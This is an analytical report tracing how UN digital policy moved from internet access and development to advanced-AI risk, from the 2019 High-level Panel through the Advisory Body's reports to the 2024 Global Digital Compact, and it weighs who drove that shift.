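# How UN digital policy took up the risks of advanced AI: from the 2019 digital cooperation panel to the Global Digital Compact

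## What UN digital policy covered from 2019 to 2021

Since 2018, the United Nations has used the term "digital cooperation" for joint work by governments, companies and others on the social, legal and economic effects of digital technology. At first this work was mostly about who had an internet connection, who could afford one, and what people in poor countries could do with it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a panel of experts on digital cooperation in July 2018. The panel's terms of reference do not contain the words "artificial intelligence". In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), which came out of the same line of work. In it they agreed to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a recurring Global Dialogue on AI governance.

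In about five years, a UN policy about getting people online led to a world scientific panel on AI. Warnings about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, grew much louder over the same period. The panel's existence does not show whether these warnings led the UN to create it, because a scientific panel could serve either of two agendas. The AI safety agenda consists of proposals to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether people misuse it or lose control of it. The development agenda consists of proposals to give poorer countries internet access, skills, computing power and a share in the benefits of technology.

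There are four rival explanations:

- The Secretary-General and his staff led the change, by proposing UN machinery for AI before states had asked for it.
- AI scientists, companies and safety groups led it, by persuading the UN that advanced AI was dangerous enough to need a world forum.
- Governments led it, because they had their own reasons to want AI on the UN's agenda and only they could adopt the text.
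- The change was smaller than it looks, and development remained the main subject throughout.

### Timeline, July 2018 to September 2024

Most of the dates from 2022 onwards come from *Global Digital Compact*, a page where Digital Watch, a Geneva-based digital policy observatory, followed the negotiations. Earlier dates come mainly from UN documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | Guterres convenes the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation (the 2019 panel) |
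| June 2019 | The panel reports |
| November 2019 | UNESCO's member states order a draft standard on AI ethics |
| June 2020 | Guterres issues his Road map for Digital Cooperation, with plans for a technology envoy and an advisory body on AI |
| September 2020 | In a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, states promise to improve digital cooperation and ask Guterres for recommendations |
| September 2021 | Guterres proposes the Compact and a Summit of the Future |
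| November 2021 | UNESCO's member states adopt the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI |
| October 2022 | The ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden take charge of the talks on the Compact |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March to June 2023 | Governments and others discuss eight topics for the Compact, AI among them |
| May 2023 | Guterres publishes a policy brief on what the Compact should contain |
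| October 2023 | Guterres forms the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body); Zambia takes Rwanda's place in the talks |
| 1 April 2024 | The first full draft of the Compact appears, with a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI |
| September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its final report; states adopt the Compact at the Summit of the Future |

### How the UN produces a text

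The entries in that table differ in authority, and much of the argument over who led the change turns on the difference.

Members of the 2019 panel served in a personal capacity, and they noted that not all of them supported every recommendation. Governments do not have to respond to an expert panel's report, and neither does the Secretary-General who requested it.

The UN's civil service, the Secretariat, produces the Secretary-General's reports, which appear under his name. In them he can promise actions within his own power, such as appointing an envoy or convening an advisory group, and urge states to do the rest. The policy brief of May 2023, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), is one such document. States had invited Guterres to send them "action-oriented recommendations" before the summit, but they were free to ignore them.

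Governments negotiated and adopted the Compact, so its statements on AI carry more weight than the same statements would in any of the earlier reports.

The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted the Compact. On matters like this one, the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations. They carry political weight and can create new UN bodies, as one did with the Scientific Panel in August 2025, but they place no legal duty on states or companies. The fifteen-seat Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. None of the events up to 2024 described in this report depended on a Council vote.

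The President of the General Assembly usually picks two ambassadors to run a negotiation as co-facilitators, by custom one from a richer country and one from a developing country. They hold consultations, write the drafts and chair the meetings. The Compact's co-facilitators were first the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden, then those of Sweden and Zambia. They circulated a list of "possible structural elements" in February 2024 and a "zero draft" in April, followed by a series of numbered revisions as delegations asked for changes. According to Digital Watch's list of meetings, delegations had held three readings of the zero draft by 16 May.

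The second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* lists international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, among the foundations of digital cooperation and states the Compact's goal without limiting it to any field. The adopted version omits humanitarian law from that sentence and applies the commitments only "in the non-military domain". The drafts alone do not show which delegation wanted these changes.

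States normally adopt such texts by consensus, which means without a vote because no state asks for one. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, since a government can let a text pass and then announce that it dissociates itself from a particular paragraph. Near the end of the talks, the co-facilitators often use a silence procedure. They send the draft to every delegation with a deadline, typically a few days away, and the draft counts as agreed if no delegation objects in writing by then. A single objection "breaks silence" and reopens the talks. This method favours wording that no government strongly opposes, so a phrase in the final text shows only that every government could tolerate it. To find out who wanted the phrase, one has to go back to the drafts and the reports that came before them.

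### The 2019 panel

Guterres appointed twenty people to his panel and gave them nine months to do the work. Melinda Gates, co-chair of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and Jack Ma, executive chairman of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, co-chaired it. The other members included serving ministers from Botswana, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, the economist Jean Tirole, the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf of Google, and Edson Prestes, a professor of informatics from Brazil. Eight governments, including China's, and several foundations helped pay for the work.

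The panel and its secretariat consulted more than 4,000 people from 104 states, 203 companies and 125 civil society organisations, and made study visits to China, India, Israel, Kenya and Silicon Valley, according to *High-Level-Panel for Digital Cooperation Launches Report & Recommendations*, the United Nations press release issued with the report. The panel later conceded that it had not entirely avoided favouring male and Western voices, and only 3 per cent of its core participants were under thirty.

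In the UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation's *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), the members set out eleven recommendations in five groups:

1. **An inclusive digital economy and society (1A to 1D).** By 2030 every adult should have affordable access to digital networks and to digital financial and health services. The panel also wanted a platform for sharing "digital public goods" (software, data and content that anyone may reuse), policies for women and marginalised groups, and agreed measures of inclusion.
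2. **Human and institutional capacity (2).** Regional and global "digital help desks" would advise governments, companies and civil society.
3. **Human rights and human agency (3A to 3C).** The UN would review how human rights law applies to new technology, social media companies would work with governments and rights experts on abuses, and AI systems would meet certain standards.
4. **Trust, security and stability (4).** A "Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security" would support existing norms on state conduct in cyberspace.
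5. **Global digital cooperation (5A and 5B).** The Secretary-General would open consultations on new arrangements, and might appoint a technology envoy.

The order fits the terms of reference, which directed the panel towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets states had set for 2030 on poverty, health and other issues. The first substantive chapter opens with mobile money, digital identity documents and online selling, then covers the cost of data and the share of deaths that go unregistered. It presents AI as a useful tool. AI might sift pooled data on health and farming, and UNICEF was already using it to map schools from satellite images. On jobs, the panel's members saw little value in trying to predict whether robots and AI would create more work than they destroyed.

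The 2019 panel proposed three models for organising digital cooperation without choosing among them: an enlarged version of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual open meeting on internet policy; a loose group of expert networks that would write voluntary norms; and a "digital commons" with working groups led by different organisations. None included a body to assess the science of AI, although Canada and France had announced one, the International Panel on AI, in December 2018. The 2019 panel listed it among existing initiatives but did not discuss it further.

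#### Recommendation 3C

The panel's main advice on AI is in one of its eleven recommendations. The panel wrote that people should be able to explain the decisions of "autonomous intelligent systems" and that humans should remain accountable for using them. It also wrote, "Life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines." It called for audits and certification schemes to check AI systems against engineering and ethical standards, which governments and others would develop together.

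The reasoning behind 3C is mostly legal. Courts assume that they can trace a decision back to a person. If an AI system refuses somebody a home loan or health care, responsibility might lie with those who built the system, those who chose its training data or those who put it to use, and each can blame the others. The panel therefore called for explanations and a real chance to appeal. It also worried that systems trained on patchy data would repeat old patterns of discrimination in ways that were hard to see.

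The sentence on life and death concerns weapons that select and kill targets on their own. Guterres had called for a ban on them in November 2018, and the panel backed him. The panel objected to humans handing over a decision that should be theirs. Its objection did not address the possibility of a machine resisting its operators.

The text of 3C gives little reason to read it as an early part of the AI safety agenda, even though audits and certification have since become common in proposals for governing advanced AI. The standards it names are transparency and freedom from bias, and the panel did not settle who would do the auditing, who could act on a bad result, or whether more capable systems should face stricter tests.

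#### What the report contains on general or uncontrollable AI

None of its 68 pages, including the notes, covers general AI, superintelligence or the loss of human control over AI, though a few passages come close to these topics.

The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation observed in its chapter on trust that governments had reason to keep AI research secret, because "future breakthroughs could dramatically shift the balance of power". The note to that line cites Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*, a book on competition between China and the United States. The panel's members worried about rivalry between states and the damage it does to scientific exchange.

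In the security section of its 2019 report, the panel expected AI to make cyber-attacks harder to predict and better able to adapt in real time. It cited IBM researchers who had hidden known malware in video-conferencing software and set it to activate when it recognised a particular person's face. This is the closest the report comes to the safety agenda, since AI-assisted hacking is one of the misuses that safety researchers now study. The report covers the subject in one sentence, among pages on bank theft and election interference.

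The panel used the term "human agency", which appears in the heading above 3C, mainly to discuss how algorithms steer people's choices, for example to keep them looking at a screen. The term could also mislead readers who know it from later debates.

The report's notes hint at the risks of advanced AI more than its text does. Note 10 refers to the Asilomar Principles of 2017, drawn up by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Several of these principles deal with catastrophic risk, self-improving systems and superintelligence. The panel cited the list as one of several sources on values and ethics, but its own nine values, from inclusiveness to harmony, do not reflect the principles on those subjects. It also cited AI Impacts, a research group that studies when machines might match human abilities, on the falling price of computing. The panel's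 donors included the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that works on global catastrophic risk.

Whoever compiled the notes knew where to find these ideas, but that does not show that the panel considered and rejected them. Its members wrote that they had touched some important topics "briefly or not at all". The panel had a development mandate, nine months to work and a need for consensus, all ordinary reasons to leave out a contested forecast. The report is good evidence of the panel's priorities, but it gives no evidence of what its members privately thought about advanced AI.

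### The Road map of 2020

After the report came out, the Secretariat contacted member states and more than 300 organisations, and over 100 replied. Expert round tables then discussed the recommendations, each led by volunteers known as champions. The Future of Life Institute was one of the champions for AI. Guterres drew on the round tables' advice for his formal response, the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), document A/74/821. The document is dated 29 May 2020, but the UN's web page, the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, gives 11 June as the date of issue.

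That was early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the document reflects this. Schools and offices had moved online in countries with good connections, but people elsewhere could not do the same, so the lack of access that had concerned the panel was now an emergency. Hospitals and the World Health Organization were also facing cyber-attacks.

The plan of action has eight areas, in this order:

1. **Global connectivity:** a baseline for the connection a person needs, a definition of "affordable", and a group of investors to look for new sources of finance.
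2. **Digital public goods:** support for open-source software, open data, open standards and open AI models.
3. **Digital inclusion:** a coalition of governments and others, with annual scorecards.
4. **Digital capacity-building:** a network and a joint facility under two UN agencies, to match requests for training and advice with those who can supply them.
5. **Digital human rights:** UN-wide guidance on checking new technologies for their effect on rights.
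6. **Artificial intelligence:** an advisory body.
7. **Digital trust and security:** a possible statement of principles for all member states to endorse.
8. **Global digital cooperation:** a stronger Internet Governance Forum.

Guterres announced that he would appoint an Envoy on Technology in 2021 to advise the UN's leadership and serve as a first point of contact for outsiders.

#### Connectivity

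According to paragraph 13, about 93 per cent of the world's people lived within physical reach of mobile broadband or internet services, but 53.6 per cent used the internet and an estimated 3.6 billion people did not. In the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest, only 19 per cent of people were online, compared with almost 87 per cent in developed countries.

Since 93 per cent of people had a signal but under 54 per cent used the internet, about 39 per cent of humanity, roughly three billion people, lived within range but were offline. They made up about five-sixths of everyone without internet, so missing masts and cables could account for only the remainder. Guterres pointed to price and skills as barriers. In 19 of the least developed countries, 5 gigabytes of fixed broadband cost more than a fifth of average monthly income, while the UN's target for a basic service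 was 2 per cent or less. He cited Myanmar as an example of what policy could do. After competitors entered the market there, the price of a SIM card fell from $150 in 2013 to $1.50 in 2015. Women were less likely than men to be online in two out of three countries, and the gap was widening.

#### Artificial intelligence

AI has paragraphs 53 to 57 for the diagnosis and 88 and 89 for the remedy, seven paragraphs out of 96.

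Guterres first cited a forecast that AI would add nearly $4 trillion in value to markets by 2022. He then wrote that AI could "significantly compromise the safety and agency of users worldwide". As examples, he said that lethal autonomous weapons might make life-and-death decisions without human intervention, and that people had already used deepfakes (synthetic audio and video of real people) to influence public opinion. He repeated his call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons and noted that states were discussing them under an existing treaty on conventional arms.

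Paragraph 56 lists three problems he saw in how the world was handling AI. Developing countries were largely absent from the main forums. More than 160 sets of AI principles existed, with no common platform to bring them together. Many governments lacked the expertise to oversee the technology or to use it for development. These problems all concern who takes part and how well prepared they are, not whether the technology itself might be getting too powerful to manage.

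The last danger on the list is discrimination. Guterres wrote in paragraph 57 that advances such as facial recognition and digital identification must not erode human rights or deepen inequality. In an earlier passage on surveillance, he warned that facial recognition software may misidentify members of minorities and that biased systems may deny people loans.

The proposed remedy was a multi-stakeholder advisory body of governments, UN agencies, companies, academics and civil society groups. It would advise Guterres and the wider world on how to make AI "safe and sustainable", worthy of trust, respectful of human rights and a force for peace. Its members could also use it to share good practice and discuss technical standards. IISD (2020), the news service of a sustainable development institute, highlighted the plan as one of three action points, alongside the envoy and the human rights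 guidance. The UN set up the Advisory Body more than three years after the proposal.

The gaps are much the same as in 2019. The seven paragraphs contain nothing on general AI, systems that might escape human control, the use of AI to help make biological or chemical weapons, or what more capable models might do in future. The description of the advisory body's task includes the word "safe", which could be read broadly, but Guterres did not define it, and the only dangers he had named were weapons, deepfakes and discrimination.

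Two passages elsewhere in the United Nations Road map show how much its concerns differed from those of later AI debates. Guterres introduced the section on spam, data breaches and attacks on hospitals by recalling that the General Assembly's first resolution, in 1946, dealt with atomic energy. People who want international control of advanced AI now often use that comparison. He also urged everyone to promote "open artificial intelligence models" because they would help poorer countries, provided they respected privacy and did no harm. Whether developers should release the most capable models openly has since become one of the main disputes in AI safety.

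The Road map was written before most people had seen what large language models could do. OpenAI posted its paper on GPT-3, the model family that later led to ChatGPT, on 28 May 2020, one day before the date on the Road map. Arguments about losing control of AI were older, as the panel's own notes show, but in the spring of 2020 few governments had seen a system that made those arguments look urgent.

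### UNESCO's Recommendation and *Our Common Agenda*

The most detailed UN text on AI from these years came from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, which has its own membership and its own assembly, the General Conference. In November 2019 the Conference told UNESCO's Director-General to prepare an international standard on AI ethics, and it adopted the result on 23 November 2021. UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation* describes it as the first global standard on the subject, backed by all 193 member states. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, took no part in the decision because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not return until 2023.

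States apply UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) "on a voluntary basis". It covers ethical questions at every stage of an AI system's life, from research and design to dismantling, and for everyone involved, including end users. The opening chapter lists the issues at stake, which include jobs, health care, education, the media, privacy, policing, democracy and the environment, and puts special emphasis on the power of algorithms to reinforce existing bias. The eleven policy areas include data, gender, culture and labour, but none has safety or security in its title. On some points the Recommendation is firmer than anything Guterres had proposed. Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* highlights its explicit bans on using AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour.

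UNESCO's member states wrote in one sentence that, "in the long term", AI could challenge "humans' special sense of experience and agency". The rest of the sentence concerns self-understanding, autonomy, worth and dignity, so the issue was how people would see themselves when machines did what only living beings could do before, rather than loss of control over machines. The preamble gives far more space to a complaint that Guterres had also made in the Road map, that low- and middle-income countries had too small a voice in the debate. By the end of 2021, the UN had policy on AI, much of it within the development agenda.

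The Compact began with a request from governments. Member states made twelve commitments in their 2020 declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary. One was to improve digital cooperation, according to *Digital cooperation is key to Our Common Agenda* (2021) by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Member states also asked the Secretary-General for recommendations. He responded in September 2021 with the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a report on nearly all of the UN's work, from vaccines to how economists measure growth. It called for universal internet access by 2030 "as a basic human right" and proposed a Summit of the Future where leaders would agree on what to do next.

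The Global Digital Compact was one item in that programme, listed in the summary alongside a new agenda for peace and talks on outer space. Its purpose, as quoted by Digital Watch, was to "outline shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future for all". Guterres suggested six subjects for it, in this order: connecting people who are offline, preventing the internet from fragmenting, giving people a say over their data, applying human rights online, creating accountability for discriminatory or misleading content, and regulating AI.

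The same report deals with large-scale dangers separately from digital policy. Guterres wanted the UN to publish a regular report on global risks and to have an emergency platform ready for complex crises. Paragraph 15 lists the threats from which this generation should save the next. They are poverty, hunger, injustice, war, pandemics and climate change, along with many dangers that nobody can yet fully predict. The list does not include AI, which Guterres placed with the digital proposals, beside internet access and data. In the 2020 Road map he had offered states guidance on AI and a forum for sharing good practice, but now he suggested that they discuss regulating it.

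## The case that the Secretary-General and the UN Secretariat led the change

By the end of 2021 Guterres had proposed a technology envoy, an advisory body on AI and the Compact itself, and all three later came into being. Neither he nor his staff had a vote on the Compact, but officials in that position can influence the outcome before governments vote. They choose the experts who study a problem and the words in which delegates first hear of it. They often write the first proposal too, so governments begin by amending the Secretariat's ideas instead of writing down their own. This advantage was probably larger than usual on AI. Guterres spoke in 2023 of a "huge skills gap" in governments, and a foreign ministry without AI specialists has little to start from besides the Secretariat's ideas.

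Officials also influence procedure, which can matter as much as the text. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that the Compact's 2027 review may depend on an early decision about its scope "that almost nobody is watching". Schoemaker heads work on digital technology at the United Nations University's policy research centre.

If UN officials led the change, the main ideas on AI should appear in the Secretariat's papers before governments' texts, and should change little before reaching the Compact. The record of 2023 and 2024 supports the first prediction better than the second.

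### The policy brief of May 2023

Guterres published his policy brief on the Compact six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of it concerns development. He divided his proposals into eight groups, A to H. In the early groups, he asked for affordable internet in hard-to-reach places, $100 billion in pledges for connectivity by 2030 and a million trained "digital champions", a quarter of them in Africa. AI comes in group G, together with "other emerging technologies".

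The passages on AI are sharper than those of 2020. Companies were racing to sell AI before anyone had fully assessed the consequences, Guterres wrote in the United Nations brief, and it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than a chatbot. He asked member states to:

- launch "urgently", with industry, a joint research effort to make AI systems safe, interpretable and "aligned with human values";
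- consider requiring that a minimum share of AI investment go to governance and alignment;
- consider a fund for research and preparedness on "existential risks that could arise from ungoverned AI evolution";
- set up a high-level advisory body on AI;
- agree guidelines for particular industries, document cases of harm and train regulators;
- consider banning uses of technology that human rights law cannot justify.

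The first three belong to the AI safety agenda. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Neither the 2019 panel's report nor the Road map contains anything comparable. The idea for the fund came from the High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, another group Guterres had appointed, and he asked states only to consider it.

In the brief, Guterres proposed neither a scientific panel on AI nor a separate meeting of governments on AI, though one would expect both if the brief had been the model for the Compact's AI commitments. Instead, he proposed an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up the whole Compact.

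### The nuclear comparison, 12 June 2023

A month later Guterres opened a press briefing on a different paper, about false information and hate speech online, by talking about AI. He called the alarm over generative AI, which produces text and images, "deafening" and said it was loudest from the people who had designed it (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, 2023). He told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and said, "We must take those warnings seriously."

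Guterres expressed support for an AI agency while answering a reporter's question, according to the UN transcript *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. The reporter asked whether the UN should bring governments together on AI that September. Guterres replied that one member state was already planning a summit and that he would not compete with it. He promised a scientific advisory board within days and an advisory body on AI in the autumn. He then said he would be "favourable" to an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that they are not diverting it to weapons.

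He liked the IAEA's expertise and the fact that it had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He also said that several groups had already discussed the idea and that only member states could create such an agency, so this was a cautious endorsement of other people's proposal.

Immediately after the nuclear comparison, Guterres warned that generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing". He spent most of his prepared remarks on lies and hatred on social media, attacks on peacekeepers' reputations, and business models that reward outrage. This counts against any claim that the AI safety agenda had become his main concern. Still, he chose to open a briefing on misinformation with existential risk, which he had no need to mention.

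Guterres's vocabulary was also changing. The 2019 panel had used "human agency" mainly in discussing how algorithms steer people's choices. When a reporter asked Guterres to weigh AI's dangers against its benefits, he called the possible removal of human agency "the central question". He then stated the worry about loss of control plainly, this time in his own words, saying that AI must not develop in a way that "creates a monster that nobody will be able to control".

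### The statement to the Security Council, 18 July 2023

In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres left AI off the list of threats from which this generation should save the next. He went further at the Security Council's first debate on AI, which the United Kingdom had convened. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Security Council to Ensure Transparency, Accountability, Oversight* (2023), he argued that the UN Charter's concern for "succeeding generations" gave the organisation a mandate to deal with long-term global risks, and that "AI poses just such a risk".

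The Secretary-General warned that terrorists, criminals or states might use AI to cause death and destruction on a vast scale, and that systems might malfunction. He called the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology "deeply alarming". He said that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks, and that doing nothing about these would be a failure of duty to present and future generations. He also spoke at length about disinformation, discrimination and development, so severe harm was only one of his subjects. But in May severe harm from advanced AI had been the subject of a suggested research fund, and by July it was his reason for UN involvement.

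On institutions he became less specific. He welcomed calls "from some Member States" for a new UN entity and named three possible models:

- the IAEA, which inspects;
- the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), through which governments agree safety standards for air travel;
- the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research and has no power over anyone.

He also gave reasons why AI would be hard to govern, and two of them weaken the comparison with the IAEA. AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can cross the world "leaving very little trace", and private companies lead the field. The IPCC is the closest of his three models to what states later agreed to.

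As a first step, the Secretary-General announced that he was convening an advisory board to report on options by the end of the year. In May he had asked member states to set up such a body, but he had the power to convene one himself without negotiation.

### The Advisory Body

#### Members and working methods

The Advisory Body was the Secretariat's main instrument on AI, and Guterres chose its members from governments' nominations and a public call for candidates. The terms of reference provided for 38 members and a secretary, and the published list has 39 names.

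The co-chairs were James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Carme Artigas, who was at first Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. The members included Mira Murati of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Omar Sultan Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, and academics from China, Russia, Senegal and Trinidad and Tobago, among other countries. Another member, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, while Abeba Birhane, also a member, was better known for studies of racist and sexist material in AI training data. A group this varied was unlikely to agree on how dangerous advanced AI was, and its reports represent a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full.

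A small secretariat in the Technology envoy's office supported the members, using money from outside donors. After publishing their interim report, the members received more than 250 written submissions and consulted over 500 experts in 18 "deep dives", each on a single subject such as children, agriculture or security. They met in person three times, in New York, Geneva and Singapore.

The remit of the UN's AI advisory body is some of the best evidence that the Secretariat set the agenda. Guterres's office gave the body's 39 prominent members until 31 August 2024, shortly before the Summit of the Future, to deliver a second report, which could include detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". Governments had not asked the UN for such a study.

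#### The interim report, December 2023

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI set out five principles in its *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), along with seven functions that one or more institutions should perform. It declined to propose any single institution at that stage. It divided the functions into 15 tasks and estimated how long each would take to establish. Scientific assessment and scanning for new risks would take 6 to 12 months, while enforcement, verification and an emergency capacity with "off-switches" would take 36 months.

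The first function was to assess where AI was heading, perhaps every six months, through an expert-led process "similar to the IPCC". This proposal is much closer to the eventual Scientific Panel than anything in the May brief. About three months later, the Compact's co-facilitators included a panel in their zero draft.

Members gave advanced AI a few sentences. They noted concern about "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI" that might threaten humanity's existence, and added that people disagreed about how to assess this. In a later passage, they wrote that AI models could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain and that "rogue AI escaping control" could not be ruled out. They wanted a body to grade current and upcoming models on a scale of risk, up to "untenable". All of this goes beyond the Road map. But they called any complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and instead sorted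 risks by who or what might be harmed, from individuals to ecosystems, with no separate category for loss of control.

In its reply to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, sent after the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on AI in March 2024, the US government called any proposal for new panels, funds or processes "premature". It argued that the IPCC had worked because climate scientists already agreed on much, whereas AI researchers disagreed even about what counted as evidence. A panel's findings would therefore reflect its members' intuitions. US officials also wanted the Advisory Body to make clear that its final recommendations were not a call for action in the coming UN negotiations.

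That request suggests that American diplomats expected the experts' proposals to influence those talks. States still agreed to a panel six months later. The Secretariat's supporters can fairly cite this as a case where an idea from appointed experts survived opposition from the country with the most to lose from it, though other governments may have wanted a panel for their own reasons.

#### The final report, September 2024

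Members made seven recommendations in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

| Recommendation | What it would do |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Report each year on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties; issue quarterly digests on AI for development and extra reports on new risks |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare practice and, voluntarily, share information on serious AI incidents |
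| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, evaluate them and find gaps |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data |
| Global fund for AI | Pay for computing, data, models and testing tools where countries lack them |
| Global data framework | Set common definitions and principles for AI training data |
| AI office in the Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General |

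The final report by the experts Guterres had picked does not recommend the joint alignment research effort or the fund for existential risk that he proposed in May 2023. The global fund it does recommend would help poorer countries get access to AI, with safety tools as one of its uses. The experts wrote that they had talked to people who feared even extinction, that they did not know which future was more likely, and that they had kept to "near-term opportunities and risks". Between the brief and the final report, the Secretariat's process kept the proposed institutions but dropped most of the content specific to AI safety. The experts did not put that content forward, so no government needed to remove it.

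Some concern with severe risk remained. Members suggested that the new AI office begin its work on the policy dialogue with "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions". This topic bears directly on advanced AI because it covers the levels of danger at which a developer or regulator should act, and the plans for acting. However, the suggestion appears in a box on possible first-year tasks and has much less weight than a recommendation.

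### The survey of experts

The Advisory Body asked the Technology Envoy's office to find out what specialists were worried about. The office ran the AI Risk Global Pulse Check from 13 to 25 May 2024 and received answers from 348 people in 68 countries. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the following 18 months. Some 74 per cent expected technical change to speed up, and 89 per cent expected adoption to speed up.

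The respondents also rated 14 kinds of harm. The shares below combine "concerned" and "very concerned".

| Kind of harm | Share |
|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation and impersonation | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised groups | 67% |
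| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

The two about AI systems doing things nobody intended ranked lowest of all 14. Misuse, which is also part of the AI safety agenda, ranked near the top.

The question covered only the next 18 months, to November 2025, so experts who ticked "slightly concerned" may still have thought a disaster from loss of control likely within ten years. For so short a period, 42 per cent is rather high. The envoy's office invited people from its own and the Advisory Body's networks and added others on recommendation, so the figures describe specialists around the UN process rather than the whole field.

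Half the respondents were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, which includes the United States. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated unintended autonomous actions at 2.95 on average, while the other half rated them at 3.28. Contrary to a common assumption, loss of control was not mainly a rich-country worry in this sample.

### The decision on an agency

The members considered the question in their terms of reference and answered no for the time being. They wrote that the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far" and that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation.

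They also explained why the IAEA was a poor fit. Its founding bargain let countries share the benefits of nuclear energy if they guaranteed not to turn it into weapons. That works because nuclear weapons need particular materials, cost a great deal and are hard to hide, whereas weapons that use AI may be cheap and easy to hide. Governments also control most nuclear infrastructure, while the most powerful AI is spread across companies and states.

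The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI left the door open, with examples of what might justify a change of mind:

- the prospect that someone was developing AI that nobody could control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which members said was not present in the AI of the time.

In the meantime, the scientific panel could commission research on the question. Members acknowledged that governments that waited until the danger was visible might act too late, because AI systems are so fast and opaque. They did not define the triggers precisely enough for anyone to tell when one had been met, and they left the decision to member states.

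Guterres's failure to get an AI agency is the hardest fact to explain if the Secretariat led the change. He had publicly supported an agency twice, his office had written the question of creating one into the terms of reference, and he had chosen everyone who would answer it. He could decide that the UN would discuss an agency, but governments' reluctance counted for more than his preference, and his own experts cited that reluctance as a reason against creating one.

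### The criticism that the plan centralised too much

A draft of the Advisory Body's final report leaked in July 2024. Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, accused the body of making the Secretariat a "superstructure" over work that others were already doing. He made the criticism in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (2024), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute.

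He argued mainly that a body of 193 states with conflicting interests would be slower than the G7 group of rich democracies, the OECD (a club of mostly wealthy countries) and the new government AI safety institutes, which had moved quickly because they were small or like-minded. It would also bring geopolitical quarrels into technical work. He preferred overlapping networks, in which one forum can fail without stopping the rest. He added that a small group of people holds most of the data about AI, whereas climate science rests on observations that anyone can check. He objected in particular to a UN standards exchange that would judge other bodies' standards, and he thought an AI office should be "a facilitator rather than a policymaker". He saw the UN's proper task as spreading access and skills.

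The published report partly answers these criticisms. It describes the AI office as "light and agile" and as the "glue" between existing efforts. It proposes that the office borrow staff from other UN agencies, and it accepts that the UN should "step aside" in some areas. To support the need for a global forum, it notes that 118 countries were party to none of seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN. That is a good reply to the claim that existing networks were enough, because a fast forum is of limited use to a government outside it. The report leaves Kerry's complaint about functions largely unresolved, since the exchange would still evaluate standards and the office would still report to the Secretary-General.

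Kerry also wrote that Guterres had initiated the Compact and had been "a prominent voice" for a global body to govern existential risks from AI. Because Kerry was a critic, his account is useful support for the idea that the Secretariat was pushing for the change.

### Amandeep Singh Gill and the continuity of staff

Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, worked on almost every stage of this history. He was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 2016 to 2018. According to American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, he helped secure agreed recommendations on AI in autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018, and UNESCO's draft on AI ethics in 2020. He was executive director and co-lead of the digital cooperation panel in 2018 and 2019, according to *Amandeep Gill*, an OECD conference biography.

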